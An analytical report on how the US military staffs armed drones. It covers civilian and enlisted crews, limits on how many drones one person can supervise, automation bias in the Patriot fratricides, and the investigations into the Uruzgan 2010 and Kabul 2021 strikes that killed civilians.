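Handing over a drone in transit poses little difficulty, because the next crew doesn't need to know about anything below. But civilians could not spend all their time on transit. Five drones on 22-hour flights spend a total of 20 hours in transit, so one civilian crew on duty around the clock could fly nearly all of it if the flights were perfectly staggered. In practice, two drones would sometimes be in transit together and sometimes none would be. Norton expected the civilians to fly surveillance when no drone was in transit, and a handover during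 surveillance could do harm.

Suppose a civilian crew has watched a house for six hours and saw two children go in through the back door in the morning. A wanted man arrives, and a uniformed crew takes the controls with five minutes to decide. The children are now out of sight, so the new crew knows about them only if someone mentions them. The departing crew may not think to, because a detail that seemed unimportant during surveillance can become decisive once an attack is possible. Screeners who have stayed on shift can provide some of this information, as can the written messages between crew and analysts. The recorded video can also help, but five minutes is too short to review all six hours of it.

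A fresh crew may also help. People who have spent hours looking for a fighter may wrongly conclude that they have found one, and newcomers may question that conclusion. Norton did not measure either effect, so the case against these handovers rests on reasoning. But Norton did recognise the danger in a related case, recommending a military crew from the start if a drone might have to fire in its own defence against a threat from the ground, because a handover would probably be badly timed and add to the confusion. The same reasoning applies to a surveillance flight that turns into an attack.

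A squadron could avoid the problem by assigning uniformed crews to any flight that might lead to an attack, but this would leave civilians with little to fly beyond transit, because nobody knows in advance during which of the 22 hours a crew will fire a missile. Keeping a uniformed crew on standby would use up the saving.

Enlisted pilots avoid the problem because they are in uniform and may fire. Each post filled by an enlisted pilot saves about $60,000 a year, compared with about $68,000 for a civilian, and doesn't require the handovers that civilians do. Norton calculated that a squadron would have to convert two and a half patrols' worth of crews to enlisted pilots to match the saving from one patrol's worth of civilians. This greatly overstates the advantage of civilians, because a patrol's worth of civilians is 20 people and a patrol's worth of pilots is ten.

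### The Army's Gray Eagle

The Army already had enlisted soldiers flying a large armed drone. The Gray Eagle, a newer relative of the Predator, takes off and lands automatically. Operators direct it by pointing and clicking on a screen, whereas the Predator also has a stick and throttle. A Gray Eagle company has 128 people for 10 to 12 aircraft, including 46 enlisted operators, ten warrant officers who specialise in drones, 26 repairers and one commissioned officer, who commands the company.

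The Army's crews are cheaper than the Air Force's, but the Army does not seem to use fewer people to fly. The company's 56 operators and drone warrant officers could sustain nearly three patrols at the Air Force's standard of 20 crew members per patrol. Its 10 to 12 aircraft could sustain about the same number at four aircraft per patrol. Automatic take-off and landing does reduce the need for launch and recovery operators, who worked in teams of ten in the Air Force.

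Counting everyone, the Army company has between 43 and 51 people per patrol, compared with about 133 in the Air Force. This comparison is much less reliable because the Air Force figure covers its whole Predator and Reaper workforce, while the Army figure covers one company and leaves out contractors, schools and any analysts in the United States who process its video. The whole company also deploys with its division, leaving no spare crews at home, so it needs another company to relieve it, whereas an Air Force squadron fights from its home base indefinitely.

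The two services also give their crews different work. A Gray Eagle crew usually works for one ground commander, who tells it where to go and what to do. A Reaper crew may support several units in one flight and must work out how best to help each. On some missions it receives a list of possible targets, and the aircraft commander makes the final decision to attack. Air Force leaders told Norton that this responsibility calls for an officer. Norton accepted much of this argument but also found that each service's culture shaped its choice, with the Army describing the same job as operating a machine and the Air Force describing it as flying.

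The Army's training record is a reason for caution. GAO reported in January 2017 that 61 of the Army's 73 drone units flew less than half of the yearly minimum of 340 training hours in fiscal 2015. An Army review had found that drones had a higher accident rate than the Army's other aircraft, and officials said poor training had contributed. The Army was not short of operators, since it had filled more than 100 percent of its posts from 2012 to 2015. Operators in all eight focus groups said that lawn care, cleaning and guard duty kept them from training, according to Fox News (2016), which quoted GAO. These figures cover Army drone units in general, so they do not prove that enlisted Gray Eagle crews are less safe than officers would be, but they suggest that a unit may treat cheaper operators as spare labour, and that the lost training then offsets part of the saving in pay.

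### Enlisted pilots, civilians and contractors after the study

The Air Force was arguing about enlisted pilots before Norton's study came out. In September 2015 its chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, was two months away from a decision. Losey (2015) reported in *Enlisted pilots?* that Welsh had no doubt enlisted airmen could fly drones, but worried they might resent earning less than officers for the same work.

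Senior enlisted leaders disagreed. Chief Master Sergeant Matthew Caruso of Air Force Special Operations Command thought the service was not ready, partly because it had not worked out the legal implications of enlisted airmen releasing weapons. Chief Master Sergeant Victoria Gamble of Air Mobility Command pointed out that the Air Force had used enlisted pilots in earlier shortages and said it needed them again. Gamble was right that enlisted pilots had served before. A 1926 law required at least a fifth of the pilots in the Army's tactical air units to be enlisted in peacetime, and the last enlisted pilot in the Air Force retired in 1957.

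Enlisted sensor operators already guided missiles onto people with a laser, so Caruso's worry applies only to who may decide to release the weapon. Norton found that every service reserved that authority for officers when precision weapons were used, but described this as a common practice and did not trace it to a law. Air Force lawyers raised a separate objection, reading a statute as allowing only officers to be rated as pilots. The text Norton quotes allows only officers to be rated as "flying officers", which does not obviously prevent a sergeant from flying.

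The Marine Corps had a compromise for its smaller, unarmed drones. Enlisted Marines flew them while an officer planned and directed the mission, and an experienced officer could command several drones at once. Norton doubted that this would work for the Predator and Reaper, because a supervising officer could not see enough of what each crew was doing from their control stations. The study recommends designing future stations to allow this arrangement.

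The Air Force did adopt enlisted pilots, but on the Global Hawk, which carries no weapons. According to GAO, the service told Congress in March 2018 that the aircraft offered the ideal environment for them. Choosing the Global Hawk left Caruso's question unanswered and limited the saving, because Norton had priced the pilots in Predator and Reaper squadrons.

There was less progress on using civilians. In January 2017, seven months after Norton's study, GAO reported that neither the Air Force nor the Army had evaluated to what extent civil servants could fly drones. That July, an Air Force board considered some civilians for test pilot posts, including drone test pilots, which fits Norton's suggestion that test squadrons could use civilians because those squadrons do not fight. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2018) found that the Navy and Marine Corps had not considered the alternatives to military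 operators.

Meanwhile, the Air Force and the Army were both paying contractors to fly some of their drones, and neither had analysed the cost before deciding to do so. Norton lacked the contract data to compare contractors with anyone else. Neither service had examined the option that Norton did price.

The pilot shortage that made the search urgent has since ended. In March 2016, pilots on loan from crewed aircraft held 37 percent of the Air Force's drone pilot posts. By 2024 the service no longer borrowed any, and in May of that year it had 115 drone pilots for every 100 posts.

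## Multi-aircraft control and tests of how many vehicles one person can supervise

Even with all of Norton's savings, each drone in the air still had its own pilot. A decade earlier, the Air Force had tried what it called multi-aircraft control, using a control station from which one pilot could fly up to four Predators.

### Four Predators, one pilot

The Air Force began testing the station over southern Nevada in September 2005 and declared it operational the following March. Dumboski (2006), in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*, reports that by July a squadron had flown it in the war in Iraq. Its pilots were still learning on real missions. They had begun with one or two aircraft and worked up to three, and expected to reach four by January 2007.

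The pilot was supposed to pursue a target with one aircraft while the other three watched places where little was happening. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes the same division of labour and adds that each aircraft kept its own sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator. Because the four aircraft shared only a pilot, they needed nine people on duty instead of twelve.

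*Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a thesis at the Air Force's graduate school, describes how the crew worked. An ordinary station had one seat for a pilot and one for a sensor operator. The prototype also had a seat for a second pilot, who was on call to take over one or more aircraft in an emergency. During quiet surveillance, the pilot gave each sensor operator an altitude and a block of airspace, and the sensor operator steered the aircraft within it. Enlisted sensor operators without a pilot's training were therefore doing some of the flying, years before the Air Force agreed to train enlisted pilots.

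Three years after the station became operational, it was still undergoing tests at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit*. In May 2009 General Norton Schwartz, the chief of staff, still described several aircraft per pilot as something the service wanted. SatNews (2009), reporting his remarks, notes that one crew at one station still normally flew one Predator.

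### The savings forecast

A July 2009 briefing by Colonel Eric Mathewson, who worked on the Air Force's long-term plan for drones, gives figures for multi-aircraft control by comparing three ways of flying 50 Reaper patrols (Mathewson 2009, *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*).

| Arrangement | Pilots needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot for each aircraft | 570 | |
| Multi-aircraft control | 250 | 56% |
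| Multi-aircraft control for half the patrols, automation for the rest | 150 | 74% |

The 570 consists of ten pilots for each patrol and another 70 for seven aircraft that are always on their way to or from a patrol. Under multi-aircraft control, each station would handle two patrols and one aircraft in transit, with room for a fourth aircraft if demand rose. So the forecast did not depend on one pilot running four patrols at once. (The slide gives the last saving as 64 percent, but going from 570 pilots to 150 saves 74 percent.)

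Mathewson compared the change to a container port that had gone from four operators for each crane to one operator for six cranes. The comparison makes the change look easier than it is, because a crane repeats much the same movement all day, while a Predator may circle for hours before its crew has to decide whether to kill someone.

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) gave a more cautious estimate than the briefing. It projected that multi-aircraft control and the accompanying changes would cut the operators needed for transit by up to 40 percent, and might leave some spare capacity for "specific benign missions". If transit takes 70 of the 570 pilots, a 40 percent cut would save 28 pilots, or about 5 percent of the total. The briefing, released within about two months of the plan, implies savings eleven times as large.

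Cutting the 320 pilots in Mathewson's forecast would save about $60 million a year, based on the annual figure of $186,062 that Norton later gave for a captain. This is three times what Norton's civilian options would save. But 50 patrols at the 2016 staffing level of about 133 airmen each require about 6,650 people, so even this optimistic forecast would have removed less than 5 percent of the workforce.

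### When two aircraft need the pilot

McGrogan and Schneider also estimated that the Air Force could use 45 percent fewer pilots if each controlled two aircraft, 60 percent fewer with three and 67 percent fewer with four. They assumed for this estimate that pilots could cope with any of these numbers, and tested that assumption in the rest of the thesis.

A computer model of a Predator pilot's shift adds up the demands that each task makes on the pilot's eyes, ears, hands and thinking, and adds a penalty when two tasks compete for the same one. After talking to Predator pilots in the North Dakota Air National Guard, the modelers set a limit of 60 points, above which a pilot's performance might suffer if the load lasted. In the model, the workload of a difficult mission with one aircraft exceeds that limit about a tenth of the time.

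| Aircraft per pilot | Pilots saved | Time over the limit, all aircraft on quiet surveillance | Time over the limit, with one unplanned event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | almost none | 5.9% |
| 3 | 60% | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 67% | 21.5% | 29.3% |

Adding a third aircraft saves another 15 percent of the original number of pilots, and adding a fourth saves only 7 percent more. The fourth also more than quadruples the time over the limit on quiet missions. A quiet mission with four aircraft is harder than a difficult mission with one.

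Most of the overload comes from tasks that happen at the same time. In one simulated shift with two aircraft, the pilot has to type commands for one while flying the other with stick and throttle. Tasks like these each score under 20 points alone but 57 to 70 together, because the pilot has to look at two screens and think about two places. In a run with three aircraft, the load rises from 54 to 131 when a third task arrives.

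Shift changes also become a problem, because a pilot who takes over four aircraft needs four consecutive briefings and has to give four more at the end. In the model, these handovers fill 40 percent of a shift of a few hours, compared with 20 percent for a single aircraft. Handovers are easy work, so including them makes the averages look better than they should. When McGrogan and Schneider removed them from one demanding run with four aircraft, the pilot was over the limit for 36 percent of the remaining time.

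Pilots can avoid overload by delegating, postponing or dropping a task, or by switching between tasks. All of these can harm the mission. A drone that arrives late may miss what it was sent to observe, and a sensor operator who is also steering has less attention for the picture. The thesis models workload and checks the model against what pilots said about their jobs. It doesn't estimate the harm to missions or how often an overloaded crew misidentifies someone.

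### Why it lapsed

In 2019 Darren Moe, a senior director at General Atomics, told Janes that the company had developed a multi-aircraft control system several years earlier but that "it was not adopted". No clear official explanation for this seems to be public.

The workload results suggest an explanation. Multi-aircraft control reduces the number of pilots needed if most patrols are quiet, but commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted armed drones for raids, convoys and strikes. Nobody could know in advance which of a pilot's four aircraft would become busy. The station's designers added an on-call pilot for this, but if that pilot has to sit in the station, it has two pilots for four aircraft, a ratio of 1:2. General Atomics' later system fits this explanation, since the company offered it only for transit and routine surveillance.

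Interest in having one pilot control several aircraft continued after the station was gone. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on drone capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that having people physically fly each Predator and Reaper "can't happen in the future". He wanted one pilot to oversee a fleet of small drones that mostly flew themselves, with a human still deciding on strikes.

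### The Defense Science Board's diagnosis

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense, examined why unmanned aircraft needed so many people. Murphy and Shields (2012), the co-chairs of its task force, write in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* that the terms of reference included a focus on reducing the cost of weapon systems and the number of people deployed forward.

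The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) blames the way the Pentagon bought the aircraft. It explains that drones such as the Predator began as remotely operated demonstrators and were rushed into service for the wars before anyone had given much thought to which mental tasks a computer could take over. Units then used them for jobs their designers had not foreseen, which the automation handled badly, and the usual response was to add people.

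Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* reproduces the board's staffing figures. One Predator patrol required 76 people for maintenance and 52 to process its video and other data, while pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 percent of the staff.

The analysts were the part of the workforce most likely to grow, possibly by more than any saving in pilots could offset. Elsewhere in the report the board, evidently counting differently, says each patrol needs 19 analysts and warns that new cameras able to film a whole town at once could raise that number to 2,000.

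As a remedy, the board recommended that computers handle takeoff and landing, follow the route and help interpret sensor data, so that one operator could manage several vehicles, with a person still making critical decisions such as whether to fire. Onboard sensors should warn of faults to reduce maintenance, and software should sort and filter video for the analysts. The board also told the services to buy this software separately from the aircraft and to own the code, so that they could improve it without going back to the original manufacturer.

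The board warned against what it called the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. Automation changes what the remaining people do and what they need to know. It can also move work elsewhere. The board expected automated vehicles to need smaller crews but probably more maintainers.

Its chapter on human-robot interaction casts more doubt on ratios than its chapter on purchasing does. It found that most unmanned systems still needed at least two people per vehicle, one to operate it and one to look at the data or protect the operator. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had shown one operator controlling four unmanned combat aircraft, but only when everything went to plan. The programme had not explored what happened when a vehicle failed badly or the situation suddenly changed.

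The board called it a fallacy to defend such ratios, as their promoters often do, by pointing to air traffic controllers, who handle many aircraft at once. When an airliner has engine trouble, the controller clears the airspace around it and the pilot on board deals with the engine. A drone has no pilot on board, so its supervisor has to do both jobs, switching from watching dots on a screen to flying a damaged aircraft whose condition they may not know.

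### Fan-out

Engineers have a simple formula for the number of vehicles one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed the idea in the early 2000s for people who control robots. It uses two times. Neglect time, N, is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time, I, is how long the operator needs to set it up for the next such spell. Then

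F = N / I + 1

If a drone can fly for 10 minutes alone and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to five others while it flies, which makes six in all.

The result assumes that the operator turns to each drone at the moment it needs help. In reality the drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, hasn't noticed the problem, or needs time to recall what this drone was doing. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, and Paul Mitchell added this waiting time, W, to the formula:

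F = N / (I + W) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting, the estimate for the same drone falls by half to 10 / (2 + 3) + 1, or three vehicles, even though the automation is no worse.

Neither version accounts for the consequences of delay. A survey drone that circles for three extra minutes wastes some fuel, but if an armed drone has found a man who will be out of sight in two minutes, the same delay means either losing him or letting someone decide without a proper look.

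### How often demands collide

An average can also hide how often two vehicles need the operator at once. Suppose that one person supervises four aircraft, that each needs the person's full attention for a share p of the time, and that they do so independently of each other. The chance that two or more need it at a given moment is

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

The second term is the chance that no aircraft needs attention, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. If p is 10 percent, P = 1 − 0.656 − 0.292, or about 5 percent, which is about 75 minutes a day. If p is 30 percent, P is about 35 percent, or more than eight hours a day.

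If each aircraft needs 30 percent of an operator's time, four aircraft need 120 percent, so one person could not keep up even if the demands never overlapped.

The formula can also test the fan-out of six. Each drone needs 2 minutes of attention in every 12, so six drones take up all of the operator's time, and the operator can keep up only if they need attention one at a time. If the demands arrive at random, two or more drones need attention at once about 26 percent of the time.

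In combat, the demands on an operator's attention overlap, and one event can affect several aircraft. When fighters ambush a convoy, every drone near the road becomes busy at once, and the commander may send more. Jamming can cut the links to several aircraft together, and bad weather can force them all to change course. An enemy who understands the system can also stage several incidents at the same time.

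If all four aircraft need attention during the same 10 percent of the day, the average workload is unchanged, but they all need the operator at once for 2 hours and 24 minutes a day. If the aircraft were independent, this would happen for about nine seconds a day. A buyer who measures average workload during training flights will not see the difference.

### What the experiments measured

*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on operator capacity, in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. Their performance and awareness of the situation got clearly worse at 16 missiles. The results also suggested a more general rule that performance falls once an operator is busy more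 than 70 percent of the time. Under this rule, one person could supervise four of the drones that each take a sixth of a person's time, rather than the six given by the simple fan-out formula.

Each of the sixteen missiles required less work from an operator than each of the four Predators. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators only chose where to send them. They did not have to study a video and work out who was in it.

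*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting time to the formula for how many drones one operator can control. In a simulation of several identical, independent drones, this lowered the estimated capacity by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay arose because operators had lost track of what was going on. Letting the drones act on their own unless the operator objected shortened the queue, but capacity was still 36 percent lower than the simple formula implied.

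Some studies have tested tasks closer to finding people and objects on the ground. Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005), in *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two, navigating, watching for faults and searching for targets. An autopilot improved both navigation and search, which supports the Defense Science Board's advice to automate the flying. The study measured whether pilots found targets, so it does not show how often a supervisor would mistake a harmless person for a target.

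Field trials have used more vehicles but measured their operators less. In May 2011, at Fort Hunter Liggett in California, one operator directed a ScanEagle drone, an unmanned Yamaha helicopter and two virtual aircraft by delegating tasks to them instead of steering them. NASA describes the event as a chance to collect data on performance and workload, and lists reduced workload among the interface's features.

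DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) aimed to put a group of drones under a single mission supervisor. In tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, which DARPA reported in March 2019, Tigershark drones flew alongside up to 14 simulated aircraft. The aircraft shared information, divided up the tasks and continued with the plan after losing contact with the supervisor. The trial tested whether the aircraft could complete the mission, and it could not measure supervision while the link was down.

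OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), another DARPA programme, aimed for swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots in a city. It held its last field experiment at a mock town at Fort Campbell in late 2021. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the swarm commanders' workload, measured with body sensors. Their workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions.

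This is the strongest evidence that one person can direct a very large group of robots. The commander gave orders to groups of robots, which then worked out the details. But only a few people served as commanders, and the robots read printed markers that stood in for hostile fighters and bombs. Such markers are never ambiguous, so the robots did not have to tell a man with a rifle from a man with a spade, which is a large part of what drone crews do.

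| Trial | Vehicles for one person | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles | Retargeting performance, awareness, share of time busy |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Several simulated drones | Waiting time and estimated capacity |
| Dixon, Wickens and Chang | 1 or 2 simulated drones | Navigation, fault detection, finding targets |
| NASA | 2 real and 2 virtual aircraft | Operator performance and workload |
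| CODE | Real drones with up to 14 simulated ones | Mission tasks, with and without a link |
| OFFSET | More than 100 robots | Commander's workload, mission completion |

The published results do not include how often supervisors mistake civilians for fighters, so an army could not tell from them how a ratio of 1:4 affects civilians.

Newer projects have raised the number of vehicles without closing that gap. *HADRON* (Casado Fauli, Malizia and colleagues, 2024) describes a project, funded by the Belgian military, to build an interface through which one expert would oversee several drones and step in only for critical manoeuvres or malfunctions. Software would also label people and vehicles as friendly, hostile or unknown, and the supervisor would depend on those labels when deciding where to look. The planned system has yet to undergo trials.

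In November 2026 a company in Los Angeles reported software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, acknowledge that their best-measured results come from aerodynamic simulation and space operations. The figure of 200 is how many aircraft the software can coordinate, not how many a person can supervise. In their design, a human approves consequential actions. If each aircraft needed one approval an hour and each approval took a minute, the approvals would take 200 minutes of work an hour, which would require five people under the 70 percent rule.

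### Supervisors who stop checking

Too little work is also a problem. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial and report when it made an unusually large jump. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more jumps. Radar operators had the same trouble, as do other people who watch screens on which almost nothing happens.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013) reports an experiment in which volunteers supervised simulated vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted for almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the session but kept checking back at intervals, so distraction doesn't always harm performance. However, the tasks were fairly predictable, and a real attack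 may come between checks.

A person supervising four quiet drones may be bored for three hours and overloaded for the next ten minutes. Adding a fifth drone to keep the supervisor awake makes those ten minutes worse. A fighter pilot who directs drones from the cockpit, as the Air Force plans with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, will not be bored but could still be overloaded.

Supervisors may also accept the machine's output without question, even when they are awake and watching, which researchers call over-trust or automation bias. The best-known military case is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that can detect, classify and engage targets almost by itself.

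On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on its radar. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery, which was missing some of its communications equipment, could not easily check with others. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

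The Defense Science Board investigated Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That made some sense for the attack the designers had in mind, in which many missiles would arrive at once and crews would have no time to discuss them. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

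With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very accurate classifier produces a dangerous share of false alarms. Suppose it mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile and detects every real missile. Over the campaign it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that has seen only real attacks in training has no reason to expect so many false alarms.

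The Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for years, to find out what had gone wrong with the crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argues that automation had turned the crews from operators into supervisors without anyone working out what the new job required. They had little to do for most of a shift, but then had to understand within seconds what the system was doing, judge whether it was right and overrule it if it wasn't, which is harder than operating it by hand.

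The Army had trained crews mostly with drills, in which they practised a fixed sequence until they were fast. Drills prepare a crew well for an attack that unfolds as expected. But to recognise that an object labelled a missile is really a friendly aircraft, a crew has to know how the system classifies objects and when it tends to be wrong. Hawley argues that this expertise takes long and varied practice, and that an army that keeps moving its soldiers to new posts has difficulty building it.

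The Defense Science Board's 2012 report addressed the opposite problem, that operators distrusted their unmanned systems and left useful automation switched off. It recommended training to "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". The Patriot crews had received similar training. Training can instead teach supervisors to match their trust to the machine's reliability at a given task, which means showing them its failures, including ones that look like successes.

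If Hawley is right, a force that gives each supervisor more vehicles cannot also save money by choosing less-trained people. It could afford to train its supervisors better. Multi-aircraft control saves about $186,000 a year for each pilot's post it removes, enough to pay another pilot of the same rank for a full year of practice, though not for the instructors or simulators. The 2009 savings forecasts included only the pilots no longer needed.

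## The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes: what larger crews did and did not prevent

The experiments on supervising several vehicles did not measure how often people mistook civilians for fighters. Military investigators have reconstructed two attacks in which American personnel made that mistake, one in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2010 and the other in Kabul in 2021. In both, every drone had its own crew rather than sharing a pilot with three others, and many more people were watching the video or reading reports about it.

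### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February, a US Special Forces team and Afghan troops were waiting for daylight to search the village of Khod. Some miles away, more than 30 people were travelling in vehicles that came to form a convoy of three. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes them as students, shopkeepers, mechanics, men hoping to find work in Iran, and people going to medical appointments or visiting relatives.

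The Americans had intercepted messages about insurgents massing to attack them, and they took the vehicles for reinforcements. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, six minutes after two of the vehicles flashed their lights, the team told a gunship crew that the ground commander intended to destroy the vehicles. He still had to establish that the people inside had weapons and posed an imminent threat.

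Major General Timothy McHale led the investigation, and the ACLU's *Targeted Killing FOIA Database* lists his file as released in 28 parts in May 2011. The geographer Derek Gregory uses it to reconstruct the night in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The people involved were in six places:

- At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator flew a Predator. A safety observer joined them shortly before the attack.
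- At Hurlburt Field in Florida, screeners and other analysts studied the Predator's video.
- Near Khod, an air controller talked to the aircraft by radio on behalf of the ground commander.
- At Kandahar, a special operations headquarters had the video on a giant screen.
- At Bagram, the next headquarters up could also see the vehicles on a screen.
- Two Kiowa helicopters carried the crews who would fire. They could not see the Predator's video.

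In *Kill Chain*, a HuffPost extract from a book by the journalist Andrew Cockburn, one analyst on the Florida team watches the video, another types up conclusions, and a screener forwards them to Nevada by text chat. The chief screener was a contractor. That night the officer in charge doubled every position because the team had several vehicles and dozens of people to follow.

The screeners soon reported children. What they wrote and what the Predator's crew then told the air controller were not the same.

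| Local time | Screeners' message to the crew | Crew's message to the air controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36 to 05:38 | At least one child near a car, then two | A possible rifle and "two possible children" |
| 05:40 to 05:41 | A man helped a child into the car | Possible use of human shields |
| From 07:10 | The vehicles are leaving the area and are too far away to be outflanking the troops | Not passed on |
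| After 07:30 | 21 men of military age, no women, two possible children | The same, with the children described as in their early teens |
| Soon afterwards | One adolescent | One adolescent |

The crew added the word "possible" to the first report of two children. The pilot told McHale that they did this whenever they were unsure of a screener's judgement. On the intercom, the sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The claim about human shields came from a scuffle the crew thought they saw in the back of a pick-up, but they didn't ask the screeners about it.

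The screeners also made mistakes. They reported no women, although there were women in the vehicles, and they eventually reduced their count of children to one adolescent. Doubling the team meant that more people watched the same video, which came from a camera about 14,000 feet up with a narrow field of view.

CNA (2018), in a paper on human control of autonomous weapons, states that the ground force did not know the analysts had reported children. The radio transcript at least partly contradicts this. The air controller heard about the possible children and asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. When the crew settled on one adolescent, he replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. So the warning reached him in a weakened form, and he had a reason to discount it.

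The screeners' other warning never reached him. The lead screener saw that the vehicles had passed every road they might have taken to attack, and she wrote to the crew twice to say so. The coordinator answered that it was too soon to tell. A few minutes later the pilot told the air controller that the road was turning south, back towards the troops. The pilot later defended this to McHale as the most cautious interpretation, meaning cautious on behalf of the soldiers at Khod.

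Staff at Kandahar could have caught the error, since they had the video and could read the screeners' messages. The captain on night duty had been in the job for three weeks and had little training. He usually monitored eight to ten operations at a time, although this was the main one that night. The operations log has no entries for two hours after 05:36, and he didn't wake anyone. A major would normally have held his post but was away planning another operation, and the three remaining senior officers were asleep.

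The ground commander had asked for helicopters as a precaution, but this message also changed on its way through the headquarters, and the crews understood that troops were already under attack. Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015), a blog post that quotes Cockburn's book, says that before firing, the crews were told of at least three weapons and 21 men of military age and were cleared to engage, but heard no mention of children or adolescents.

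The helicopters attacked with Hellfire missiles and then rockets. The Predator did not fire. Its crew had been watching for about three and a half hours, but the helicopter pilots were the ones who stopped the attack, when they saw people in bright clothing, of the kind Afghan women wear, running from the vehicles.

*U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) gives the official count as up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The campaigner David Swanson gives the survivors' count as 23 dead. McHale found that the Predator's crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also found that the command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence they had. General Stanley McChrystal, the international force's commander, reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones. The remedies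 he announced, which did not include additional staff, were better training, standard terminology and new guidance for drone crews.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The Kabul strike took place during the evacuation from the city's airport, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans there. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command (2021), said at a press briefing that his command received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the day and a half before the strike, some of them conflicting. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

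That morning, as many as six Reapers were watching a compound that Central Command associated with the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and the drones followed it for the next eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. He picked up and dropped off colleagues, visited what turned out to be the group's office, and loaded the car with heavy containers. The analysts feared the containers held explosives, but they appear to have been water jugs, according to Lambert (2021), in *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

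At 4:51 p.m. Ahmadi backed the car into a residential compound about three kilometres from the airport. Two minutes later a Hellfire missile hit it, killing three men and seven children, by the official count in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). The dead included Ahmadi, three of his children and a two-year-old, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* (2021).

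Six Reapers need at least twelve people at the controls. The aircraft were supporting a strike cell, a team that combines intelligence from different sources and directs attacks. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places the cell in Qatar. The cell's commander, who decided to attack, was in Kabul.

The defense secretary asked Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, to investigate. Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved, and found no violation of law. He attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Because the cell already suspected that the Corolla carried a bomb, it interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. "What I found is the disconnects were an aggregate process breakdown," Said told reporters, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon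 investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

Said and McKenzie described the time pressure differently. Said stressed that the cell had only hours to absorb what his own team had studied for weeks. McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, because the cell had followed the car for eight hours, but he also said there had been no time to establish a pattern of life, a record of what a person does on ordinary days. The cell used its eight hours to collect observations that fitted its suspicion, with no record of Ahmadi's ordinary days to compare them with.

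The cell reported two adults at the scene, one in the car and one beside it. When Said's team reviewed the video, they found evidence of a child in the footage from two minutes before launch. He said the evidence was not obvious even in hindsight and that "you have to be looking for it."

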